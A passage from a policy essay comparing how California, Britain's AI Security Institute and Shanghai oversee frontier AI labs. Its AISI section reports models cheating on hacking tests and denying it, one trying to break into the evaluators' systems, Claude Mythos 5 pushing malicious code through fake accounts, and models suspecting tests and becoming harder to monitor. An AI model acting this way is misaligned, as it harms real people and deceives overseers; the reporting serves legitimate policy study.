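Personal connections probably mattered more than lobbying budgets. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reports that Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying the state on this and dozens of other policies in the first half of 2024. It also reports Newsom saying that decisions on bills like this one can depend on how persuasive the last caller was. Transformer's opinion piece *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* names some likely callers. Andreessen's firm had hired a confidant of Newsom's as a lobbyist. Ron Conway, a major Democratic donor with stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly lobbied hard against the bill.

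The industry clearly had the intent that Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture requires. It is much less clear that the veto moved policy away from the public interest, as the standard also requires, because serious people disagreed about the bill. It is even less clear that fear of losing tax revenue caused the veto. The legislature passed SB 1047 easily, even though it also writes the budget and would have had to fill any gap the bill caused. It had already weakened the bill by dropping a planned division of the state technology department that would have handled oversight and enforcement, according to KQED. But if dependence on the industry's taxes had controlled California's policy, we would expect legislators to have stopped the bill themselves. The governor's national ambitions and friendships with donors explain the veto at least as well.

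The industry was divided too. Elon Musk supported SB 1047, and Anthropic told Newsom, after amendments it had asked for, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

### What legislators removed from SB 53

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of experts to advise on a replacement. The group's best-known member was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed the bill and whose AI startup had raised $230 million, according to Fortune. Wiener drew on the group's report for his second attempt, SB 53.

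SB 53 lost several provisions on the way:

- A draft from the summer of 2025 would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. The law only makes them disclose how they use outside assessors.
- An early draft protected contractors and unpaid advisers who reported dangers. The law's special protections leave both groups out.
- Late changes limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm.

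The drafts show what legislators removed but not who persuaded them to remove it. OpenAI opposed the bill and urged Newsom to treat labs that met federal or European commitments as complying with California's rules. Anthropic endorsed the bill shortly before the final vote. Wiener also needed the signature of Newsom, who had vetoed his last attempt, so Wiener may have cut provisions that nobody had yet threatened to block.

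Lobbying, rather than expert advice, most likely explains the first two cuts, since Newsom's own advisers had favoured third-party assessment and strong whistle-blower protection. His November 2026 proposals would largely restore both provisions. The companies that lobbied against audits were trying to avoid cost and exposure, and they would have done so even in a state with no income tax.

### Campaign money in 2026

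Silicon Valley donors had put $194 million into California politics by late July 2026, according to The Mercury News' *Silicon Valley Donors Poured $194M Into California Politics* (2026). Their candidates had mixed results in the June primary, and the newspaper expected the next test of their influence to be a November fight over a proposed tax on billionaires. Many of the donors had their own fortunes to protect, so the total is a poor measure of pressure on AI rules.

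Political spending on AI policy supports both lighter and stricter regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Meta set up its own committee for California races in the same month. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. A Californian legislator who votes for strict rules can therefore attract both well-funded opposition and well-funded support.

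### Why did California get tougher during the boom?

If more AI money simply meant softer rules, California's policy should have become gentler as the money grew. It did the opposite.

| When | Tech stock pay as a share of income tax withholding | What the state did |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | About 10% | Newsom vetoed SB 1047 |
| September 2025 | About 10% | Newsom signed SB 53, without audits |
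| September to November 2026 | About 13% | Newsom signed two laws on outside checks and proposed much stricter rules, and Bonta sued OpenAI |

Newsom published his proposals on 18 November, the same day that news of Anthropic's record offering came out and the Legislative Analyst's Office warned about the deficit. He almost certainly knew how much the industry was worth to the state.

The break-in at Hugging Face is the most convincing explanation for the change. Newsom had complained in 2024 that SB 1047 was not based on enough evidence about what AI systems could do, and by autumn 2026 he had some. His proposals on incident reports and shutdowns also closely follow the break-in.

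Public opinion probably helped, but it is a weaker explanation for the timing. Polls had already found in 2024 that most people wanted AI regulated, though results on SB 1047 itself depended heavily on how the question was worded. The change was that voters and reporters began following the issue more closely.

Newsom's budget duties are more useful than political ambition for explaining why his two decisions differed. In 2024 he still had two budgets to write, but he leaves office in January, and Governor-elect Becerra will have to deal with any lost revenue. Ambition could explain either decision, since a governor thinking of running for president might have wanted Silicon Valley's donors in 2024 and a reputation for standing up to AI companies in 2026, but it doesn't explain the difference. Bonta doesn't write budgets, and he sued 13 days after the November election, when there were no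 votes left to win that year.

In August, OpenAI had asked California for a stronger law, so Newsom was proposing rules to an industry that had partly accepted the case for regulation. That makes autumn 2026 an easier test of the state's independence than it first appears.

California has been regulating AI during a boom, which may also have been the wrong time to look for leniency. Agarwal and colleagues found that state bank examiners were most lenient when unemployment was high and house prices were falling, and Delaware's legislators changed their corporate law when they feared that companies would leave. This suggests that local governments go easy on an industry when it is in trouble or seems about to leave. In a crash, California would face a $35 billion annual deficit, laid-off engineers, and labs arguing that they couldn't afford an auditor. None of the November proposals is law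 yet, and the most expensive, the shutdown power and the cap on AI that designs its successors, would be the obvious ones to drop.

### Can a lab escape by leaving?

Moving its headquarters would do little to free a lab from California's rules. SB 53's definitions don't depend on where a developer is based, and Wiener made the same point about SB 1047 when OpenAI warned that talent would leave the state. A lab in Texas could challenge the reach of California's authority in court, but it would still want Californian customers, so it would find California's rules much harder to escape than Delaware's corporate law.

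California can lose some of its AI tax revenue when engineers move away. The state taxes its residents on all their income. If an engineer moves to Texas, which has no income tax, California can still tax stock units in proportion to the time the engineer worked in California while earning them. But it generally can't tax the gain on shares the engineer already owned before moving and sells as a Texas resident. Someone with $10 million of such gains could save up to about $1.3 million by moving before selling, which is more than the maximum fine under SB 53.

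Taxes give Anthropic's newly rich staff a strong reason to leave California, whatever its safety rules. This weakens the threat of exit as an argument against regulation, because many of the people who might leave over a stricter SB 53 already have a much larger financial reason to go. Officials will also find it hard to tell why people left, so a lab could blame departures on regulation and the state would struggle to prove otherwise.

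SpaceX shows how little a headquarters matters to the tax base. Musk announced in 2024 that he would move the company's headquarters from California to Texas, calling a California law about schools the final straw. When SpaceX went public in June 2026, RTTNews still expected a tax windfall for California because many of the employees who got rich still lived there.

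## What has London gained from an AI institute close to the labs?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) employs more than 100 technical specialists who test frontier models, but they cannot order a lab to do anything. California can take OpenAI to court, but it employs few people who could test one of OpenAI's models.

### Staff, money and powers

The British government founded AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. AISI says it has £66 million a year, priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of computing, and over £15 million for grants to outside researchers. The money comes from general taxation, so no lab pays for its own tests. AISI had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024, when its *Fourth progress report* announced an office in San Francisco. The team has roughly tripled since.

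AISI has no power to demand access to a model, enter a lab, question its engineers or delay a release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that labs will give access to new models before release or disclose incidents. If AISI thinks a model is unsafe and its developer disagrees, no one has to act.

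### How AISI gets models before release

The labs give AISI their models voluntarily. In July 2026 Kanishka Narayan, now the AI minister, told Parliament that AISI already received recent core models from developers including Google DeepMind before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. AISI also gets more access than ordinary customers, including models with their cyber safeguards switched off for some hacking tests. In October 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI described their work with AISI and its American counterpart. The aim was to evaluate and strengthen the models' safeguards, according to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. Google DeepMind also has a research agreement with AISI. But no law requires any of this, so each lab decides which version AISI sees, how early and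 for how long.

The American government can also interrupt access. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the government issued a directive restricting access by foreign nationals, citing national security and a disputed security flaw. The directive covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, and AISI's British scientists are also foreign nationals. Anthropic suspended access for all customers rather than work out how to comply, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI.

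Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that by October ministers had spent weeks talking to the labs and to Washington about keeping AISI's access. He said AISI was then testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Britain is the host jurisdiction for Google DeepMind but not for the Californian labs, so it has to stay on good terms with their host jurisdiction.

### What the tests found

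*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI checked five frontier models for cheating on hacking exercises in July 2026. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. AISI built a monitor to detect cheating, refined it to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much it missed using examples staff had found by hand. Because the monitor misses some cheating, the true rates are probably higher. AISI had also misconfigured one exercise, making it impossible to solve. The model being tested then ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert.

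AISI discovered a more serious incident on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Agents in a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model must retrieve protected data from a simulated network, had used their internet connection to act against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says this caused no real-world harm.

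AISI's *Incident Report* counts 10 such runs out of 122 across several models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 was responsible in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. That leaves one case in the other 79 runs.

AISI published its report within a week, although nobody had the power to make it, and paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access, starting to monitor tests as they ran and reviewing their design, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A government tester can itself create risk, because testing dangerous abilities means letting models use them.

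AISI then rebuilt the exercise as a simulation to find out why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation.

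Newer models behaved better, but it is unclear why. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause is better training or awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI's later tests make test awareness hard to dismiss. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If a model nearly always suspects a test, its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

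### Has a finding changed a release?

AISI's work has changed safeguards. Anthropic said in 2025 that an attack devised by government testers had led it to redesign part of its defences against misuse. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a government press release, Narayan describes finding and fixing flaws before people use the systems widely.

But no lab appears to have said publicly that an AISI finding made it delay or cancel a release. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and AISI published the 96% figure on 2 December. There may be unreported cases, since a lab that fixed a problem and shipped a week late would have little reason to announce it. Outsiders can't tell whether labs have heeded AISI's warnings, which is a weakness of voluntary testing even if the labs have behaved well.

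### Does it matter that AISI is in London?

AISI offers an unusual comparison, because the same scientists test Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters a couple of miles from their Whitehall office, and several labs based more than 5,000 miles away. Their most detailed published investigation concerns a model from San Francisco, though they should know most about Google DeepMind if closeness gave them much better access.

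This is only weak evidence against the value of being close to the labs. AISI investigated Mythos 5 because the model misbehaved, and soft information about Google DeepMind would not appear in a published paper. OpenAI and Anthropic also have offices in London. Still, the evidence suggests that an institute can find serious problems in a lab's models without being near the lab's headquarters.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so AISI can test one without the lab's permission or being close to the lab. AISI found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

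London probably matters more for hiring. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, its research director, had both worked at Google DeepMind, and Summerfield also came from Oxford. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's governance team. A government without a frontier lab or strong universities nearby would have found it much harder to recruit them.

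Higher pay draws researchers to the labs. AISI advertised research jobs in 2025 at roughly £65,000 to £145,000, while Anthropic employees' reported equity averages about $44 million each, although the founders' holdings inflate that figure. AISI has grown anyway, which suggests that some researchers will give up a great deal of money for public service, for the chance to test several labs' models, or simply to stay in London. AISI may find it harder to keep them for long.

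AISI's leadership has changed quickly. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director in mid-2026. By late November the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Irving had left by October and co-founded the organisation Resolution, according to the witness list for the committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). Others have moved up within government. Jade Leung became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the prime minister's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Ollie Ilott, AISI's first director, leads the taskforce's staff, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

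The best-known moves to the labs have come from Downing Street instead. People who had advised prime ministers on AI would be more useful to a lobbying team than people who had written hacking tests. Liam Booth-Smith was the prime minister's chief of staff when the government founded AISI, and he now runs Anthropic's policy work in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. In 2026 Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took what the MP Chi Onwurah called a global lobbying role at Anthropic. He intended to keep chairing ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it on AI. In a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to it.

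### The government as the labs' customer

AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has also tried to attract investment from the labs and use their products. In February 2025 it signed a memorandum with Anthropic covering AI in public services and economic growth. In July it signed one with OpenAI covering investment in British infrastructure and closer work with AISI. The same month it announced a deal with Google Cloud that included training civil servants, and in December it signed a partnership with Google DeepMind on science and public services. Anthropic has since worked on an assistant for the government's website.

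AISI's scientists test companies that ministers are courting. British financial regulation had a similar tension before 2008, when the regulator had to consider London's competitiveness. The government's agreements with the labs bring in no fees for AISI, and they are small compared with the labs' other business. The pressure on AISI would come from ministers who had announced a partnership and would not want it to report that their partner's model had tried to plant malicious code.

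AISI published that about Anthropic's model 18 months after the memorandum, and later published an investigation that disputed the model's reasoning. So there is no sign that the agreements have silenced the testers, at least in the case where silence would have been easiest to notice. The agreements are more likely to affect ministers' decisions about whether to regulate.

### A new name

AISI changed its name on 14 February 2025, the day the government announced its memorandum with Anthropic. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told a Commons committee that "Security" better reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle (2025) added that the government was optimistic about AI. The government said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

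In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, objected to AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. It saw the partnership as a turn towards using frontier AI for defence, where such systems bring their own security risks. If it is right, AISI could end up advising one of the labs' customers as well as testing the labs.

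AISI kept working on loss of control after its name changed. It still lists alignment, control and AI autonomy among its research areas, and its main findings in 2026 were about models going beyond their instructions. The change narrowed what AISI studies, but it is poor evidence that the labs got it to stop studying frontier risks.

### The law that has not arrived

The government that took office in July 2024 agreed with a parliamentary committee that Britain needed a law on AI. It promised to publish proposals "shortly" for binding rules on companies developing the most powerful models, and to put AISI on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. Press reports in early 2025 said ministers were delaying the bill to align with the Trump administration.

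Pressure grew after the Hugging Face break-in and AISI's own incident. In September, Narayan (2026) wrote to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go. After a hearing on 13 October, Byrne said senior officials had admitted that the government had not decided how or when to act, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

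Six days later the government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly protects essential services such as hospitals, energy and water. The amendment is meant to help officials learn how cyber incidents involving AI happen and prevent them from recurring. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, later regulations will set out the details after consultation with industry. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) reads the amendment much more broadly, as giving ministers wide discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world.

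Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the bill was still going through Parliament in late November, when the Commons considered the Lords' amendments. Even on Smith's reading, it would fill only some of the ten gaps the committee found, leaving others such as liability for harm and protection for whistle-blowers. A power to inspect firms abroad would also be easier to use against Google DeepMind than against a lab whose offices, staff and servers are in California.

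The delay is consistent with corrosive capture, the kind that weakens rules, but Carpenter and Moss's standard requires proof that lobbying caused it, and nobody has shown that. The government's wish to please Washington explains the delay about as well, as does the difficulty of writing a law while ministers and departments changed.

### Would legal powers cost AISI the labs' trust?

ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to turn AISI into an independent regulator that could set and enforce safety standards for frontier models. It points out that the government has already promised AISI a statutory role and that companies' commitments remain voluntary.

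The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that making AISI a regulator would threaten its status as a trusted and independent technical body. The think tank supports a narrow law on frontier safety but wants other authorities to settle the technical details. Its largest donor is Larry Ellison, whose company Oracle sells computing power to OpenAI, but the argument should still be judged on its merits. The government has leaned towards the same view. When a peer asked in 2025 whether AISI would get binding functions, the minister's answer stressed its scientific research (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

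Labs might well share less with a body that could fine them. An engineer who shows AISI a half-finished model, or admits that a safeguard is weak, takes less risk if AISI can't punish anyone. But bank examiners have strong powers and still learn a great deal from the banks. Even with those powers, the New York Fed's examiners at Goldman Sachs worried about losing its cooperation. More awkwardly, if the labs' trust depends on AISI never being able to act, AISI can't use what it learns when a lab refuses to listen.

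Britain already has a way around this problem in cybersecurity. The National Cyber Security Centre helps companies hit by cyberattacks without fining them, while separate regulators enforce the rules. Ministers could similarly leave AISI as the tester and give another body the power to require access and stop a release. The labs would be less candid with AISI, knowing that its findings might reach the enforcer. Parliament could reduce this loss by requiring the labs to give AISI access to their models, so that AISI would depend on their goodwill only for how much they explained.

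## How does Shanghai oversee labs that it also funds?

The British government is a customer of the labs whose models it tests, but Shanghai's government is also an investor in the industry its departments supervise. It has put money into StepFun, a local developer, and pays part of other AI companies' computing bills.

### Which Chinese labs are in Shanghai?

Most of China's leading developers are outside Shanghai. Of those in the city, MiniMax and StepFun are private companies, while the Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research institute that trains its own Intern models.

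| City | Main developers |
|---|---|
| Shanghai | MiniMax, StepFun, Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Beijing | Moonshot AI, ByteDance, Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) |
| Hangzhou | Alibaba, DeepSeek |
| Shenzhen | Tencent |

Even a strict Shanghai regulator with full powers over local firms would not cover most of China's frontier AI labs, because they are based elsewhere, so the city's position is more like London's than California's.

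### How a model gets permission to launch

The main rules are national. Seven central government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023. The measures apply to anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, but not to companies and institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public.

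A provider whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities, as Xie and Zhao (2023), two lawyers at the firm Han Kun, explain. For a company in Shanghai, a filing goes roughly like this:

1. The company finishes the model. Regulators review only fully developed models, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.
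2. It checks its training data and the model's answers against a national safety standard.
3. It submits the filing to the CAC's Shanghai office.
4. Officials test the model themselves, often more than once.
5. The local office passes the filing up to the national regulator. Guangzhou's industry and information technology bureau describes this step in a guide for companies in its own city, but the procedure is national.
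6. If the national regulator accepts the filing, it publishes the service's name and number, and the provider must display them to users.

An app that calls a model someone else has already filed needs only a lighter registration with the local office. By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the full filing and 435 apps had registered, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Shanghai had 213 filed services by 11 November 2026, the news agency Cailian Press (2026) reported, up from the 137 that Shanghai's science and technology commission counted in its report for 2025. Many of these services are far from the frontier.

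Scholars disagree about whether filing amounts to licensing. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* contrasts two accounts. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang reports lawyers' view that many firms now only have to register their assessments, while Matt Sheehan, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, found that regulators had come to treat registration more like licensing. The testing in step 4 favours Sheehan's view, because a company can't launch until officials are satisfied with its model's answers.

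Chinese officials therefore examine a model before its public release, which no Californian official has the power to do. But they mainly look for different dangers. The measures require generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites subversion of the state. Under the national standard, developers must filter illegal content out of their training data at several stages, and ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* describes the whole process as focused on content control. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated the standard, and in a note to *Cybersecurity Technology* the translators doubt that officials can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese developers compete so fiercely.

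The filing system would probably have missed the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI's agents escaped during testing, before a Chinese developer would have had to file anything. A lab that used a powerful model only for its own research might never have to file it.

### The city's own law

Shanghai's legislature adopted the *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on Promoting the Development of the Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2022) two months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Most of its articles are about growth. They direct city departments to attract company headquarters, support AI firms seeking to go public, and help skilled staff with residence permits, housing and their children's schools. The city may also buy innovative AI products without an open tender.

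Article 6 makes the city's economy and informatization department responsible for overseeing the AI sector and for "promoting the development of this sector". In August 2026 the department set targets for Shanghai's software and information services industry, which includes AI. It wants the industry to reach 4 trillion yuan by 2030, with 35 companies earning more than 10 billion yuan each (Shanghai's economy and informatization commission, 2026). The US offshore drilling regulator had similarly conflicting aims before the 2010 oil spill. An official in the Shanghai department who delays a promising model is still accountable for growth targets but has no similar target for safety.

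The law's best-known concession, Article 65, lets city departments list minor violations in AI development that bring no administrative penalty. Officials deal with these through criticism, guidance and face-to-face meetings. An official of the city legislature said the law's aim was to promote the industry, according to Invest in China's *Shanghai regulation to help boost AI*. A warning for a first small offence is ordinary regulatory practice and may encourage firms to admit mistakes. Whether Article 65 weakens oversight depends mainly on what officials count as minor.

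The same article allows much stricter treatment of high-risk AI. The city is to keep a list of high-risk products and review whether they comply with the rules, under procedures the city government writes separately. This is the provision officials could most easily use against a dangerous frontier model, but it covers "products and services", so it might not apply to a model a lab is still training.

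Shanghai's law also created an expert committee on AI ethics. It writes guidelines, assesses the risks of using AI in areas such as health and public security, and advises government departments, but it can't fine a company or stop a release. China has since adopted national measures on ethical review. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* interprets them as turning ethics into a service that firms can buy from outside. If so, Chinese ethics reviewers may come to depend on their clients, as California's verification organisations could.

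### Shares and vouchers

Article 33 of the law encourages state-owned capital to invest in AI and directs the city to set up a development fund. In July 2024 Shanghai launched an AI fund of about 22.5 billion yuan, managed by the city-owned Shanghai State-owned Capital Investment. That company joined a funding round for StepFun in December 2024. In January 2026 StepFun raised more than 5 billion yuan from a group that included another fund under the same company and the investment arms of two Shanghai districts, Pudong and Xuhui. StepFun did not announce how much each investor contributed. The city's stake in MiniMax, if it has one, is less clear.

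Shanghai owns part of StepFun, so it gains when that lab in particular does well, and a safety order that delayed StepFun's next model would reduce the value of the city's shares. California collects tax from the whole industry, so it loses little if customers move from one lab to another. But shareholders can learn a good deal about a company from its management, and a fund manager who heard about a serious problem could warn the regulators. No published rule requires the manager to do so, and a warning might lower the value of the fund.

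The city also subsidises AI companies' running costs. In July 2025 it announced vouchers worth up to 1 billion yuan: 600 million for renting computing power, 300 million for using AI models and 100 million for buying training data. That is roughly £100 million, or about one and a half times AISI's annual budget. An April 2026 notice from Shanghai's economy and informatization commission opened that year's applications, in four rounds, to companies operating in the city. Applicants must rent the computing power from a provider they have no ties to, and each district government checks its local applicants first.

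Model vouchers help developers indirectly by paying part of the bill when another company uses their models. The commission's sample form lists models from MiniMax and SenseTime, an AI company with large operations in Shanghai. Applicants also list their core researchers and indicate whether each one pays tax in Shanghai.

To claim a computing subsidy, a company must list each job's start and end times to the second, the type and number of chips, the size of the model and the amount of data. Officials may check the entries against the original logs. A regulator could use this information to get early warning of a large training run, and California gets no comparable information under SB 53. But the records go to the department that promotes the industry, and they cover only computing that the city subsidises. The forms do not require the results of any safety test, although companies claiming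 model vouchers promise that their use of the models won't endanger national or public security.

### What the Shanghai AI Laboratory has found

The city does have people who understand frontier risks. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a framework for managing them. It analyses a threat in terms of where a model operates, who or what might cause harm, and which of the model's abilities would make the harm possible. Evaluators then place the model in one of three zones:

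- In the green zone, developers can release the model normally and keep monitoring it.
- In the yellow zone, they should strengthen its safeguards and control its release.
- In the red zone, they should suspend development, release or both until they have reduced the risk.

The laboratory applied the framework to 18 models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025). It put none in the red zone. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and some reasoning models were in the yellow zone for self-replication or deception. For biological and chemical risks, the researchers could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone. Newer models tended to score worse on safety in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion. Some of the laboratory's tests used Inspect, free software written by AISI in London.

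A second report, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), also titled *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, tested 13 newer models and found that a model could become dishonest on unrelated subjects when just 1–5% of the training data was flawed. It also studied agents that build up their own memory and tools as they work, which can lead to unsafe habits. Reminding the agents about safety gave only superficial protection. In hacking exercises, the models solved easy and medium tasks but failed those that needed long planning. That result covers models available by the end of January 2026, and hacking ability has advanced a long way since then.

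This is serious work, but it has little to do with overseeing Shanghai's companies. None of the 18 models in the first report came from a Shanghai company, and all eight Chinese models came from Hangzhou. The second report included one Shanghai model, MiniMax-M2.1. Neither report covered the laboratory's own Intern models or StepFun's models. The researchers chose models that were already available, so they did not need a close relationship with any developer, and their results came too late to influence a release.

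The laboratory also cannot enforce its findings, so a red rating would only be a recommendation. The national CAC could respond by refusing or withdrawing a filing, and the city's economy department could use the high-risk list. So far no public record shows either acting on the laboratory's results, though with no model in the red zone they have had no obvious occasion to.

Beijing also has expertise. The *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), another set of tests for frontier risks, comes largely from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. In November 2026 Concordia AI, which had co-written Shanghai's framework, worked with Z.AI, a developer that grew out of Beijing's Tsinghua University, to publish a framework for open-weight models (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

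### An international organisation in the city

Shanghai will also host the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed the agreement to establish it (Xinhua, 2026). The organisation is independent of the United Nations, although the UN's secretary-general attended the signing (China Economic Review, 2026). China became the first country to ratify the agreement when its national legislature approved it on 6 November (Beijing Daily, 2026).

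By then the organisation had 38 founding members, but China was still setting it up. A foreign ministry spokesman said it would focus on practical cooperation and on building skills in developing countries, according to Yicai (2026). Its announced aims would not let it inspect a lab or overrule a Chinese regulator. Members whose citizens use a Shanghai company's model will therefore have no vote like the one European privacy authorities have on Ireland's draft decisions.

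### Can the central government correct a lenient city?

Research on pollution and workplace safety gives some idea of how Chinese local governments treat important firms. *Undermining Authoritarian Innovation* (Lorentzen, Landry and Yasuda, 2014) compares how well Chinese cities carried out a national rule on publishing pollution information. Cities dominated by a large industrial firm lagged behind the others, even after adjusting for city size and wealth. The lag was worst where that firm was in a highly polluting industry.

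Political connections can also be dangerous for workers. *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) found that Chinese companies with former senior officials among their executives had two to three times the worker death rate of other companies. The difference was smaller in provinces where officials needed to meet safety targets to win promotion. Central supervision can help too. Zhang, Chen and Guo (2018) compared factories just above and just below the size at which the central government began direct monitoring, and found that monitoring cut factories' water pollution by about a quarter or more.

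The comparison between AI labs and large employers is weak when it comes to jobs. MiniMax had fewer than 400 employees shortly before it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Losing it would not noticeably change unemployment in Shanghai, a city of about 25 million people. If the city is lenient, its growth targets, its investments and the prestige of a famous lab are more likely reasons than jobs.

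The findings on targets and monitoring apply better to AI, because they suggest that the central government can restrain local favouritism when it measures what it cares about. It does measure political content, since every filing passes through the national regulator and officials test the model's answers. A Shanghai office that approved a model that produced forbidden political content would take a large risk for a small gain. Frontier risks get much less scrutiny, so city officials have more room to neglect them. This prediction is based on other industries, and nobody has tested it on AI.

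Competition between cities could add to the pressure. Beijing had 216 filed models by February 2026, the most in the country. Its officials had cut the average filing time to two months by giving companies one-on-one guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Faster filing may well matter to a developer choosing between Beijing and Shanghai. But unlike Europe's drug agencies, neither city's office can give a filing final approval, so they can compete on help with paperwork but much less on standards.

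Beijing can also punish local officials, as it did in Jilin after the Changchun vaccine scandal. That threat gives Shanghai's leaders good reason to fear a public disaster, but much less reason to look for problems that might never become public. It may even encourage them to keep quiet about a near miss.

### What outsiders cannot see

The CAC publicly lists the services it accepts, but it doesn't publish the ones it refuses, the questions its testers ask or the changes it demands. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Shanghai's office is stricter than Beijing's, or whether the national regulator has ever rejected a filing that Shanghai had approved. City departments also deal with minor violations in private meetings, which makes leniency hard for outsiders to detect.

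Because MiniMax is listed on the stock market, it must publish accounts and name its largest shareholders, which investors and journalists can examine. But the terms of the city's investment in StepFun, which would show whether the city has a board seat or a right to see safety information, are not public. Chinese journalists sometimes investigate regulators, as Caixin did over the vaccines, but they work under censorship. A British parliamentary committee published Anthropic's refusal to hand over a report, but no parliamentary committee will do the same with a Shanghai lab.

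The central government receives filings from every province, so it could compare how often the models forwarded by each local office fail national testing. If Shanghai's failure rate rose after the city bought into a developer, that would be much better evidence of capture than anything outsiders have now.

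## Can a regulator far from the labs do the job?

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, is in Brussels, about 5,500 miles from San Francisco. None of the leading American or Chinese labs has its headquarters there. The office answers to EU institutions and its budget doesn't depend on the labs' taxes, so its officials have little financial reason to go easy on the labs, but they also rarely meet the people who work at them.

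### What the AI Office can demand

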